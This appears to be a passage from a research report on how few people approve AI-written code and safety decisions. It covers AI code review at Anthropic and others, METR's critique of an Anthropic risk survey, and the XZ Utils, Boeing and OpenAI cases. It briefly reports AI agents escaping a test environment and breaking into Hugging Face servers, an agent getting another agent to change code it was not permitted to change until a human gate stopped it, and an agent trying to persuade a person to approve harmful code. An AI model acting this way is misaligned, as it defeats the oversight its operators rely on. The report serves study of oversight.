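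The survey probably exaggerates the caution. Respondents always saw the question about human work first, and the AI version emphasized the need for explanation more. Reviewers may also turn away weak AI-written changes before reviewing them. Two-thirds of Rahman and colleagues' respondents wanted tests to pass first, and 65% said a vague AI-written description made them more likely to postpone or skip a review. If people reject or ignore the worst changes this way, approval can be high among the rest even if reviewers are as careful as before.

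Agarwal and colleagues also analysed GitHub records and found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human-written rate of about 14% by early 2026. They say this runs opposite to Yu and colleagues' evidence of habituation. But more changes can get a review while the average review becomes more lenient. Whether agents' work gets independent review more or less often than people's work does depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer.

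The same ambiguity affects the survey Kerner reports, which CodeRabbit sponsored and LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, released in November 2026. In it, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging. Gao and colleagues found that changes people submitted with an agent's help usually involved no second person, but their data leave out checks by the change's author, so both findings can be true.

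LeadDev's respondents also described fairly shallow reviews. Fifty-eight percent said they understood the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. CodeRabbit sells an alternative to human review, so it has an interest in showing that human reviewers can't cope. The survey's claim that 45% see review capacity as the main bottleneck in software delivery therefore deserves less weight than Newman and colleagues' results, although both support the same conclusion.

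### What reviewers want their organisations to change

Newman and colleagues listed 14 measures that did not depend on AI review tools. Respondents marked the ones they had used or seen in use and picked the two most helpful. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a rough idea of how well people liked a measure once they had tried it:

| Measure | Had used or seen it | Chose it as one of the two most helpful | Second figure as a share of the first |
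|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change first | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| Teams write down unwritten knowledge of the code | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% | 59% |
| Authors submit only finished changes | 41% | 15% | 37% |
| Teams block very large or complex changes | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| Teams assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% | 35% |
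| Companies provide review training or shared sessions | 12% | 10% | 83% |

The two most popular measures give authors more of the work. Respondents' top-ranked measure involving AI tools does too, by having authors run an AI review before asking a person. This approach suits a team with few approvers because it uses the other 36 engineers' time without letting them approve anything. The AI review adds less protection if the AI reviewer tends to miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the code.

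Assigning more people or hours did poorly, which is surprising given how much respondents complained about volume. The question combined the two, so it is unclear whether respondents disliked having more people assigned or found that the extra hours soon filled up. Training did well, but only about 80 people had tried it, and respondents who had seen only one or two measures had few to choose from.

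Some of the other changes reviewers make or want would concentrate approval further. Of the respondents who were asked how they managed their attention, 30% had narrowed the part of the code they reviewed. This gives them fewer changes to keep up with, but leaves fewer reviewers for each part. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 15% of the 171 usable suggestions for team rules involved sending risky changes to a designated expert or another responsible person. This gives the hardest decisions to people who understand them, but also adds to their queues.

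### Who did not answer, and what nobody asked

Only 9% of the people Newman and colleagues emailed gave usable answers, and 6% finished the survey. The most overloaded reviewers may have ignored it, or may have been especially keen to complain, so the direction of the error is unknown. Rahman and colleagues recruited partly through LinkedIn, so they can't calculate a response rate.

Newman and colleagues also drew their survey sample from people who had posted at least one comment in the previous six weeks. This excluded anyone who had approved everything without commenting, the people most likely to be rubber-stamping. Interviewees mentioned such colleagues, and one said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs".

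Reviewers' answers are good evidence of strain and hurry, but they don't show how many faults got through, because reviewers can't report faults they didn't notice. Most employers may not know either, since only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production.

These surveys measure how much people review, but seldom what share of their team's approvals they give. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026), from a company that sells a review tool, puts one person's share at 40% in a typical repository, but that figure comes from project records. One team in Baltes and colleagues' posts had 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers, which could mean five each, or 25 for one person and one for each of the others. To find interviewees, Newman and colleagues ranked developers by the number of pull requests they had commented on, so the developers'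 company has some of the missing data. But the survey was anonymous, so nobody can match those counts to the answers.

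## What companies disclose about who approves AI-written work

Employers hold approval records that would show how much each person reviews. In 2026, several AI and software companies published figures from such records, but most of the figures cover how much code their agents produce, not who approves it. Anthropic's figures are unusually detailed.

### Eight times as much code per engineer

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers still read all of one another's code at the old speed, someone who spent five hours a week on review in 2024 would now need 40 hours.

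Anthropic calls the eightfold figure almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output fourfold, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. This caveat is no comfort to reviewers, who have to read the extra lines whether or not they are useful. If eight times as many lines bring four times as much useful work, reviewers have twice as much to read for the same result. (The two figures cover different groups of staff, so the comparison is rough.)

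Claude's share of the code written at Anthropic depends on what is counted. In late 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90% of the company's code, then added that this was true of many teams but not all. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share at about 50% of merged lines, or closer to 90% with single-use scripts included. By May 2026 the share of merged lines had passed 80%, a figure Anthropic considers conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work. Merged code is the better measure of the workload of approvers because single-use scripts usually never reach them, though those scripts can still do damage, such as deleting a database.

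One of Anthropic's examples suggests how much work a single person may oversee. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. At the example team's rate of 12 minutes per review, checking 800 fixes would take 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. Anthropic does not explain who approved the fixes or how closely they were checked.

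The June article warned that human review would become the bottleneck, and later in the article Anthropic says that human code review has already become one at the company. Anthropic had also said this in March in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced a product that sends a team of AI agents to review each pull request. Anthropic was already using the system on nearly all of its own pull requests.

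### Thirty thousand changes a day

The volume then grew much faster. Anthropic (2026) averaged about 2,500 merged changes a day in May and was merging more than 30,000 a day in September, according to its October article on its new code storage system.

Comparing those two numbers may overstate the rise. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), describes the company's chart of daily merges, which shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. Anthropic may therefore be comparing an average for May with its busiest day in September.

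Even so, hiring could not plausibly have kept up. If people spent 12 minutes on every change and each approver reviewed for four hours a day, Anthropic would have needed 125 approvers in May and about 1,500 at the September peak. By Naito's formula, doubling the number of approvers delays an overload by only about five weeks when output rises twelvefold in four months. Many changes are probably small, because agents can split their work into any number of pieces. But even at one minute per change, the September peak would have required 125 approvers.

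### Who still approves changes at Anthropic

In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, explains how the company manages with less human review. More than half of all code there now enters the codebase through an internal version of Claude Tag, an agent that staff direct from the chat program Slack, while engineers set its goals and keep "owning final approval". But Clinton also writes that Anthropic reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code".

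These statements are compatible only if owning approval means being accountable for a change rather than consenting to it beforehand. Some of Anthropic's codebases still require strict human approval. In others, AI reviewers can approve changes, a log records their reasons, and people check a sample weighted towards riskier changes. A person who looks at a sampled change after the merge is auditing it, and the change may already have reached customers.

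The same shift has happened earlier in the process, when Anthropic's security team assesses whole projects. Claude now rates the risk of a planned launch, and if the rating is low enough, the team that wants to launch can approve its own project.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes one team's procedure in more detail. The team builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Claude writes about 90% of the code. Every pull request goes through automated tests, an AI review for bugs and a separate security review, and an unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge. A classifier then sorts changes by risk and decides whether each one needs approval from zero, one or two people. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team's goal is for most changes to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author. In a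 public conversation with Willison, Claude Code staff said that people still review critical changes by hand, but that the team increasingly leaves the "outer layers" of the product to automated review.

This arrangement spreads approval across many people. If 40 engineers each answer for their own agents' changes, nobody has a queue of colleagues' work to review, but the team gives up the independent second person. An insider could then get a harmful change through without deceiving or recruiting a colleague, as long as the classifier rates it as low risk and the AI reviewers pass it. For the example team, the chance that somebody is in a position to try this is the 33% calculated earlier for 40 approvers.

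Whoever sets the classifier's rules also gains power. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a similar system for customers, in which a policy file sets how many people must approve changes to each part of the code and where Claude may approve. If several rules apply, the system uses the strictest. It reads the policy from the main version of the code, so people can't loosen the rules within the change they want to merge. But an edit to the policy, once merged, can remove the need for human approval from thousands of later changes, so the people who approve edits to that file may have more power than all the other approvers combined.

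Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* advises customers who install the company's AI reviewer to also set a rule requiring a code owner's approval. This is stricter than the Claude Code team's practice for its own low-risk changes.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the Claude Code team's statement that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase. This is true of most large systems, so it is less alarming than it sounds. The risk depends on whether at least a few people understand each critical part well enough to refuse a bad change to it. One employee quoted in Anthropic's June article described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

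### Claude as author, reviewer and judge

Anthropic's main evidence for letting AI do the reading is a retrospective test, in which the company found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat site. Anthropic's engineers had missed these bugs, so the test comes close to measuring the most important quality of an additional reviewer, the share of other reviewers' misses that it catches. If the example team's approvers miss six faults a week, an AI reviewer that catches a third of them would leave four.

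The test may be flawed. Clinton writes that Anthropic's review agents can draw on a memory of past incidents. If they had that memory during the test, it would have made the bugs they were looking for easier to find. Anthropic doesn't say whether it ruled this out. It also gives no false alarm rate, so the test doesn't show how much time people would have spent on wrong comments.

Since Anthropic began requiring its review agents to prove their findings, the share of pull requests that receive substantive review comments has grown from 16% to 54%. The AI reviewers are probably finding more problems, but comments are now a much less useful sign that a person has looked at the code.

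Narrow instructions send agents looking for different faults, but the experiments described earlier suggest that a security agent and a database agent built on the same model will still share many errors. Clinton argues that several agents with narrow tasks are better than one general reviewer, partly because they "do not share biases and blindspots", but that claim is too strong.

In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the pseudonymous developer paddo (2026) makes this objection to the Claude Code team's process, in which every AI reviewer is Claude. In paddo's own logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. That rate is high but hard to interpret, because one person kept the logs and judged which bugs were serious, and may have asked for a second review mainly when a change looked risky. A fresh copy of Claude might also have found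 some of the same bugs. Giving half of such changes to a fresh copy of Claude and half to a different model would show how much using a different model helps.

Anthropic also uses Claude to grade Claude's work. The June article reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, and another Claude model judged which sessions succeeded.

Clinton describes a case in which a human check worked as intended. Anthropic has an agent that investigates failures but has no permission to change code. After a model upgrade, it took the initiative to ask another Claude agent over Slack to make the fix. A human review gate caught the request. Anthropic concluded that it had to limit what agents can do through one another, as well as what each can do alone. The case also shows that a human review gate can be worth keeping even if it stops almost nothing in a normal month.

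### Fewer reverts, or fewer noticed faults

From June to September, the Claude Code team more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes in total. Wang describes revert and incident rates as the guardrail on the effort to save reviewers' time. If those rates rise, people are spending the saved time on repairs.

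The revert rate is a sensible test for ordinary bugs, but like a count of bug reports, it misses faults that nobody has found. It also misses bad changes that the team deals with by switching off the feature or merging a fix instead of reverting. The rate would fall without any improvement in review if agents began splitting their work into many small, harmless changes.

Other companies' figures are mixed. According to Clinton, the software company Intercom automatically approves 19% of its pull requests, and its downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while its deployments doubled. *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, published by the software company Honeycomb, is more credible because it is less flattering to its publisher. By June 2026, AI wrote at least 82.6% of Honeycomb's new code, and merges on its busiest weekdays had risen from about 30 to about 74. Incidents rose roughly in proportion,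 so the average change was about as likely to cause an incident as before, but customers experienced more incidents. Honeycomb now aims to make each failure easy to contain instead of holding the number of incidents steady.

Trellis (2026) is one of the few organisations to publish figures on review. Its average number of comments per pull request fell from 0.67 to 0.51, but among reviewed pull requests it fell only from 0.89 to 0.84, which is not a statistically significant change. Trellis takes this as a sign that AI-written code doesn't need more correction. But if unreviewed pull requests have no comments, the share that anyone reviewed must have fallen from about 75% to about 61%.

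*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a separate agent at OpenAI now makes most of the decisions that coding agents used to stop and ask staff about.

### Sixteen opinions about a dangerous capability

Companies also have to decide whether a model is safe enough to use or release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the evidence used in its risk assessments, including model evaluations, outside research, internal and external experts, and monitoring after release. Readers can't tell from this list how many people weigh the evidence, or how much depends on any one part of it. At Anthropic, an important conclusion in early 2026 depended mainly on 16 staff members.

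In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its tests of the model's autonomy were no longer conclusive because the model had reached the top of most of them, so the company relied mainly on an internal survey. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

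METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities of AI models, found several weaknesses in this argument. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies the survey's answer options as a significant weakness. The lowest probability anyone could choose was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. If all 16 people had privately believed the chance was 40%, which is far from a very low risk, they would all have answered "unlikely".

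Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. In the summary of its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct this.

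METR worried that people might feel pressure to give reassuring answers when their employer follows up in direct messages. It rated this a minor issue because it had no reason to think the pressure had been strong, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But following up with only some respondents can bias a survey even if nobody feels pressure. If several of the five people Anthropic followed up with had misunderstood the question, some of the other 11 probably had too, and their misunderstanding could have hidden a worry. Anthropic would have learned more by checking all 16 answers, or a random selection of them.

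The wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stronger safeguards, and staff read in the opening line that their answers would be a main input to deciding whether the model had reached that level. The key question appeared under a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also doubts that people can judge this accurately, because developers in its own randomised trials misjudged how much AI affected their work.

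METR considered the small sample a minor issue, but the 16 colleagues may provide fewer than 16 independent opinions. They work for the same company, use the same models and probably discuss them with one another. If their errors have an average correlation of only 0.2, their 16 opinions are worth four independent ones by the formula used earlier for AI judges. Asking 100 more colleagues would raise that only to about 4.8.

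METR also found a gap in the reasoning. Even if Opus 4.6 couldn't replace a researcher, AI might take over the engineering, experiments and analysis while people kept choosing the direction. Progress could then speed up dramatically without full automation, and the survey would not have ruled that out.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own evaluations suggested that the model could not do that research, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field. METR says that without this evidence it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

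Much of this reassurance came too late to inform Anthropic's original decision, since the months of uneventful public use followed the model's release. METR's agreement therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion much more than the method Anthropic used to reach it, and that method could fail with a more capable model. METR recommends larger surveys with neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It also recommends measures that don't depend on opinion, such as a company's spending on AI research and efficiency gains in its algorithms.

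The outside check also depended on a few people, a small team at METR that saw Anthropic's unpublished material. The agreement between them let Anthropic veto publication of the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR wants future agreements to permit only the removal of sensitive details. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, had the authority to request an outside review of the next Risk Report, published in August. The commentator thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so.

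### Senior sign-off at Amazon

A company can also concentrate approval on purpose, as a safeguard. The best-known example is Amazon, though the company denies it. In early March 2026, some Amazon customers could not check out or see prices, and more than 22,000 people reported problems to an outage-tracking site. Amazon blamed a software deployment. According to the Financial Times report that Rogelberg summarises, an internal briefing then described a "trend of incidents" connected partly with AI-assisted changes. In an email, senior vice president Dave Treadwell planned new safeguards, including senior sign-off on junior colleagues' changes.

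Amazon denies having such a rule. It also told Rogelberg that only one of the incidents under discussion related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents the rule as already in force and does not mention the denial. Both accounts could be partly right, since a plan in an email doesn't always become a rule. The story is too uncertain to use as evidence of what Amazon does. However, an engineer at an unnamed company told Chen and Stratton about a similar rule, so the idea is not hypothetical.

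The case for having senior engineers approve changes is that they find more faults. The expert in the earlier example needs 5.2 minutes to find the 50% of faults that a novice finds in 12 minutes. Replacing novices with experts therefore helps as long as the experts have more than 5.2 minutes for each change. If the example team's four approvers are its senior engineers, they will have less time than that once output passes about 930 changes a week, a little over twice the present load.

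The Decoder describes the sign-off as an addition to Amazon's ordinary code review, which would make the rule more robust. If a colleague misses 50% of faults and a senior engineer with 12 minutes then misses 20% of the rest, only 10% get past both. With 1.5 minutes, the senior engineer misses 82% of the rest, and 41% get past both. That is still better than the colleague alone, unless the colleague relaxes because someone more senior will look. If the colleague's miss rate rises to 70%, 57% get past both, which is worse than the colleague's original 50%, and the rule also takes up the most experienced engineers' time.

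Whether AI helped write a change is also a poor criterion for deciding if it needs senior review. Where AI writes 80% of the code, the rule covers nearly everything that junior staff submit. It also gives them a reason to hide their use of AI, and it exempts senior engineers' own AI-assisted changes, however dangerous. Amazon's briefing suggests a better criterion with the phrase "high blast radius", meaning that a failure would do widespread damage. If the example team sent only the most dangerous tenth of its changes to the four senior engineers, they would have two hours for each change. The team would need a way to identify that tenth correctly, and the Claude Code team uses a classifier for this.

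### The figures that would show concentration

Neither Anthropic's June article nor Clinton's gives the number of people who approve changes, the number of changes each person approves, or the time they spend on each one. Without these figures, an outsider can't tell whether a company relies on a few exhausted people for its approvals or has enough people to review changes attentively.

Wang lists some related figures that the Claude Code team tracks: the median and 95th percentile of human approvals per change, the number of human comments, and how long a change waits for a person. These help the team see how much human time it uses, but they would not show whether a few people give most of the approvals. If 400 changes have one approval each, the median is one whether four people gave the approvals or 40.

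Without naming anyone, a company could publish the share of approvals given by its five busiest approvers, the median and highest number of changes approved per person per week, and the proportion of changes that no person approved. The time a reviewer spends on each change is harder to measure, because the reviewer can leave it open while doing other things. The interval between opening and approving a change sets an upper limit on that time, and an interval of 20 seconds for a thousand-line change would suggest that the reviewer did not read it all.

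Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some of this private. If a company disclosed that three people approve most changes to a critical system, an attacker would learn how few people they need to bribe, threaten or impersonate. Companywide figures would reveal less, but they could also hide the worst cases, because a company with hundreds of approvers may still have a critical system where only one of them can approve changes.

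## Case reports of approvers deceived, pressured or dismissed

XZ Utils is a set of free programs for compressing files, included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer who maintained it as an unpaid hobby, was for years the only person who could approve changes to this critical system. Between 2021 and 2024, a stranger gained the same power and used it to plant a backdoor.

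### How XZ Utils changed hands

Discussions about the xz project took place on a public mailing list, so outsiders can follow the takeover message by message. The programmer Russ Cox assembled the record in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless patch. More patches followed, and Collin accepted several.

In April 2022, a person calling themselves Jigar Kumar began to complain that Tan's patches were waiting too long. In May, someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of the software. Collin apologised for the delay, wrote that "my resources are too limited", and mentioned that Tan might have a bigger role in future. In June, Kumar wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited his ability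 to care about the project, and reminded the mailing list that it was a hobby. Ens offered sympathy, then suggested that Collin give part of the work away. By the end of June, Collin described Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

Tan's powers then grew in steps, each of which would look normal in a project that was gaining a helpful second maintainer:

| Date | What Tan could now do |
|---|---|
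| By December 2022 | Merge changes without going through Collin |
| March 2023 | Build and publish releases |
| March 2023 | Receive the bug reports from Google's automated testing service |
| January 2024 | Control the project's web pages |

In February 2024, Tan published a release that contained the backdoor. According to Collin's statement on the incident, Tan created and signed both malicious releases but never had access to the parts of the project hosted outside GitHub. Collin therefore never lost control of the whole project, but he had shared the crucial right to publish what users would install.

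Andres Freund, the Microsoft engineer who found the backdoor, works on the PostgreSQL database and had no role in XZ Utils. He was running unrelated speed tests when he noticed that logging in to a machine took about half a second longer than it should. He might never have investigated if the delay had been a little shorter. He traced it to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March 2024, before most Linux versions had moved the bad releases beyond their test editions.

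The case illustrates insider risk, but fatigue created the opening. In the models earlier in this report, a tired approver misses more faults. Collin's tiredness had a worse effect, because it gave him a good reason to hand approval rights to the only person offering to help. The case also shows a weakness in the calculation of insider risk, which assumes each approver has a fixed chance of being malicious. Tan volunteered in order to misuse the role, and a project that badly needs another approver cannot easily turn down a volunteer.

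The effect of the complaints is less certain. Investigators found almost no trace of Kumar or Ens outside these exchanges, and most suspect that both were working with Tan. But Collin might have promoted Tan anyway, since he was already getting help from Tan in private and had raised the idea of a bigger role before the harshest messages arrived. The messages also resemble what impatient users send to volunteer maintainers every day, so a maintainer who treated all such pressure as an attack would nearly always be wrong.

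The attack took more than two years of competent programming, mostly on useful changes. AI agents have since made that kind of work much easier, so an attacker could now attempt this on many projects at once. Winning the approver's trust may still be the harder part. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent tried to persuade a person to approve harmful code and failed.

### Boeing employees who approved for the regulator

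In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software called MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing's own employees had approved much of the aircraft's design on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it delegates some approvals to the manufacturer's employees, as American law allows. Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, while the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 staff. Unlike at XZ Utils, approval was spread across many people, but they all worked for one company. Calculating each person's share of approvals would not have revealed that concentration.

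The most detailed official account is *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the US House of Representatives' transportation committee. It describes ordinary commercial pressure that reached the approvers through their jobs, and does not claim that anyone bribed them.

Much of the pressure concerned deadlines and training costs. Boeing was racing to match a new Airbus model, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. Anything that made the MAX look different from earlier 737s risked triggering that discount. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would lead to more certification work and training, so they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee authorised to act for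 the FAA agreed to this. The committee also found that four such employees knew of a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. It found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

An approver can go along with decisions like these without feeling corrupt, because most certification questions involve judgement, such as whether a function counts as new or how quickly an average pilot will react. An approver who knows that one answer will delay the programme, and that colleagues have worked for years to avoid delay, has a reason to find the other answer convincing. The combined effect of these approvals can be dangerous even if none of them is plainly wrong.

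Approvers may fear that resisting pressure will hurt their careers. In a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, while it was certifying the MAX, 39% of the approvers who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Both figures are self-reported, and "potential" sets a low threshold. But an approver who fears the consequences of reporting pressure is probably also reluctant to refuse an approval, since a refusal usually annoys more people.

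Under an older system, company engineers who acted for the FAA dealt directly with FAA engineers. After Boeing received broader delegated powers in 2009, its engineers in this role reported to a unit of Boeing managers, which dealt with the FAA. Their concerns then had to pass through people responsible for the schedule before reaching the FAA. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that this structure did not give the approvers adequate independence.

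Adding more approvers from the same company would do little to help the example team. Two independent approvers who each miss 30% of faults will together notice about 18 of the team's 20 faults a week. Suppose the company wants to overlook half of all faults, because fixing them would delay a launch, and every employee gives in to the pressure to let those through. The pair now stops only about nine. More approvers cannot raise that above ten, because the same pressure applies to all of them. An approver with a different employer might stop some of the rest.

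In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about how MCAS worked. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud, and prosecutors never charged the other. FAA staff could be misled even when they made the decision themselves, because they depended on Boeing for the facts.

A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation was an appropriate part of it. The FAA's acting head had told the Senate that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The House report also describes occasions when FAA managers overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, so having government employees do the review does not guarantee its independence. These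 points weaken the case for abolishing delegation but do little to rebut the finding of undue pressure, which an international panel of aviation authorities had also reported in 2019.

### What Congress changed at Boeing

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires the FAA to approve each person a large manufacturer picks to act on the agency's behalf, and lets those people speak to the FAA directly. It also forbids supervisors to interfere with their work and extends whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees. The FAA also took back some approvals from Boeing. Its inspectors issued the final safety certificate for every new 737 MAX from 2019 until September 2025, when the agency began alternating weeks with Boeing.

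An expert panel created by the act reported on the results in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews and a review of some 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The panel thought that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference by reorganising how its approvers were managed. But it found that the new structure "still allows opportunities for retaliation to occur", particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off. A law can forbid managers to threaten approvers, but it is much harder to stop a manager from holding a past refusal against an approver when setting pay.

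AI companies that have their own staff judge their models face the same problem with fewer protections. No regulator approves the choice of reviewers or guarantees that they can report to it directly. The companies also know far more about their models than any outsider does, as Boeing did about MCAS.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak and Balesni worked on the investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy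 swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

The two sides agree on little beyond that. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. It has not published the details.

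Press reports add some details that the company left out. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the company suspected a leak of model designs, and police had earlier arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. If that is right, OpenAI had a recent and serious reason to worry about insiders.

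The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. They set out their account on 8 October in a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni:

- Korbak was in close contact with outsiders because the investigation required it, and followed OpenAI's policies as they stood while the company was still writing them. Korbak says OpenAI gave the way he communicated with METR as the reason for his dismissal, and gave it only verbally.
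- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. He says he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove the access, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

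In the letter, the three also deny that they were the source of a September news article about a model design that might be harder to monitor. They point out that the article hurt their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. Balesni went further on social media, writing that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Much of the dispute is about whether the rules were clear at the time. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues say that behaviour normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next. Both could be partly true if a written rule existed and the safety team routinely worked around it with its managers' knowledge. OpenAI's records of how it treated other staff who did the same things would help settle this. The messages would help too, but the disappearing ones may no longer exist, which makes it harder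 for OpenAI to prove a leak and for the researchers to disprove one. Outsiders have no good basis for choosing between the two accounts.

### When an approver's employer can dismiss them

The three tested models, investigated failures and dealt with outside auditors, and so supplied evidence to the people who decide. Neither account describes them as approvers. The recipients of their letter included OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendations can be no better than the information staff are willing to report.

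Korbak and colleagues say that the dismissals have made people they used to work with afraid to speak. This could happen even if OpenAI acted for entirely proper reasons. An employee who hears that three people lost their jobs, but doesn't know why, may avoid everything the three had in common, including conversations with outside safety groups. A company will find this hard to prevent if it must keep the details of an investigation private.

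But this effect, though plausible, has not been observed, and the three are interested parties who had already left when they described it. The letter mentions that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, which could serve as a benchmark. If far fewer would sign a similar petition now, that would suggest a chilling effect, although staff could also have changed their minds. The letter also expressed concern that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR. OpenAI later included METR among the four organisations it admitted for its first embedded assessments in November, which is mildly reassuring.

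Constantin reports that twenty Democratic members of the House wrote to OpenAI on 29 October with 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared and with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Their letter also repeats a New York Times report that is closer to the Boeing case than the dismissals are. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees reportedly warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, the executives put a deadline ahead of a warning that later events supported, and they did not need to threaten the employees who gave it.

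The members also asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Such a promise would protect honest objectors, but it could also protect an insider who leaked model designs and called it a safety disclosure. Checks on phones and limits on outside contact make leaks harder, but they also give an employer more ways to punish a critic. A company can ease this conflict by letting someone outside management, such as a board committee or an independent arbiter, see the evidence before it dismisses a person whose job is to find fault with its products. The XZ Utils project trusted a newcomer too readily, but the remedy is more suspicion of approvers, and an employer could abuse that suspicion.

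### Three cases and no denominator

These cases are evidence that a stranger can become an approver by helping an existing approver who is tired, and that salaried approvers can give in to schedule pressure without being bribed. The OpenAI case shows only that a company can abruptly remove people who supply safety judgements while outsiders are unable to tell whether it was right to do so.

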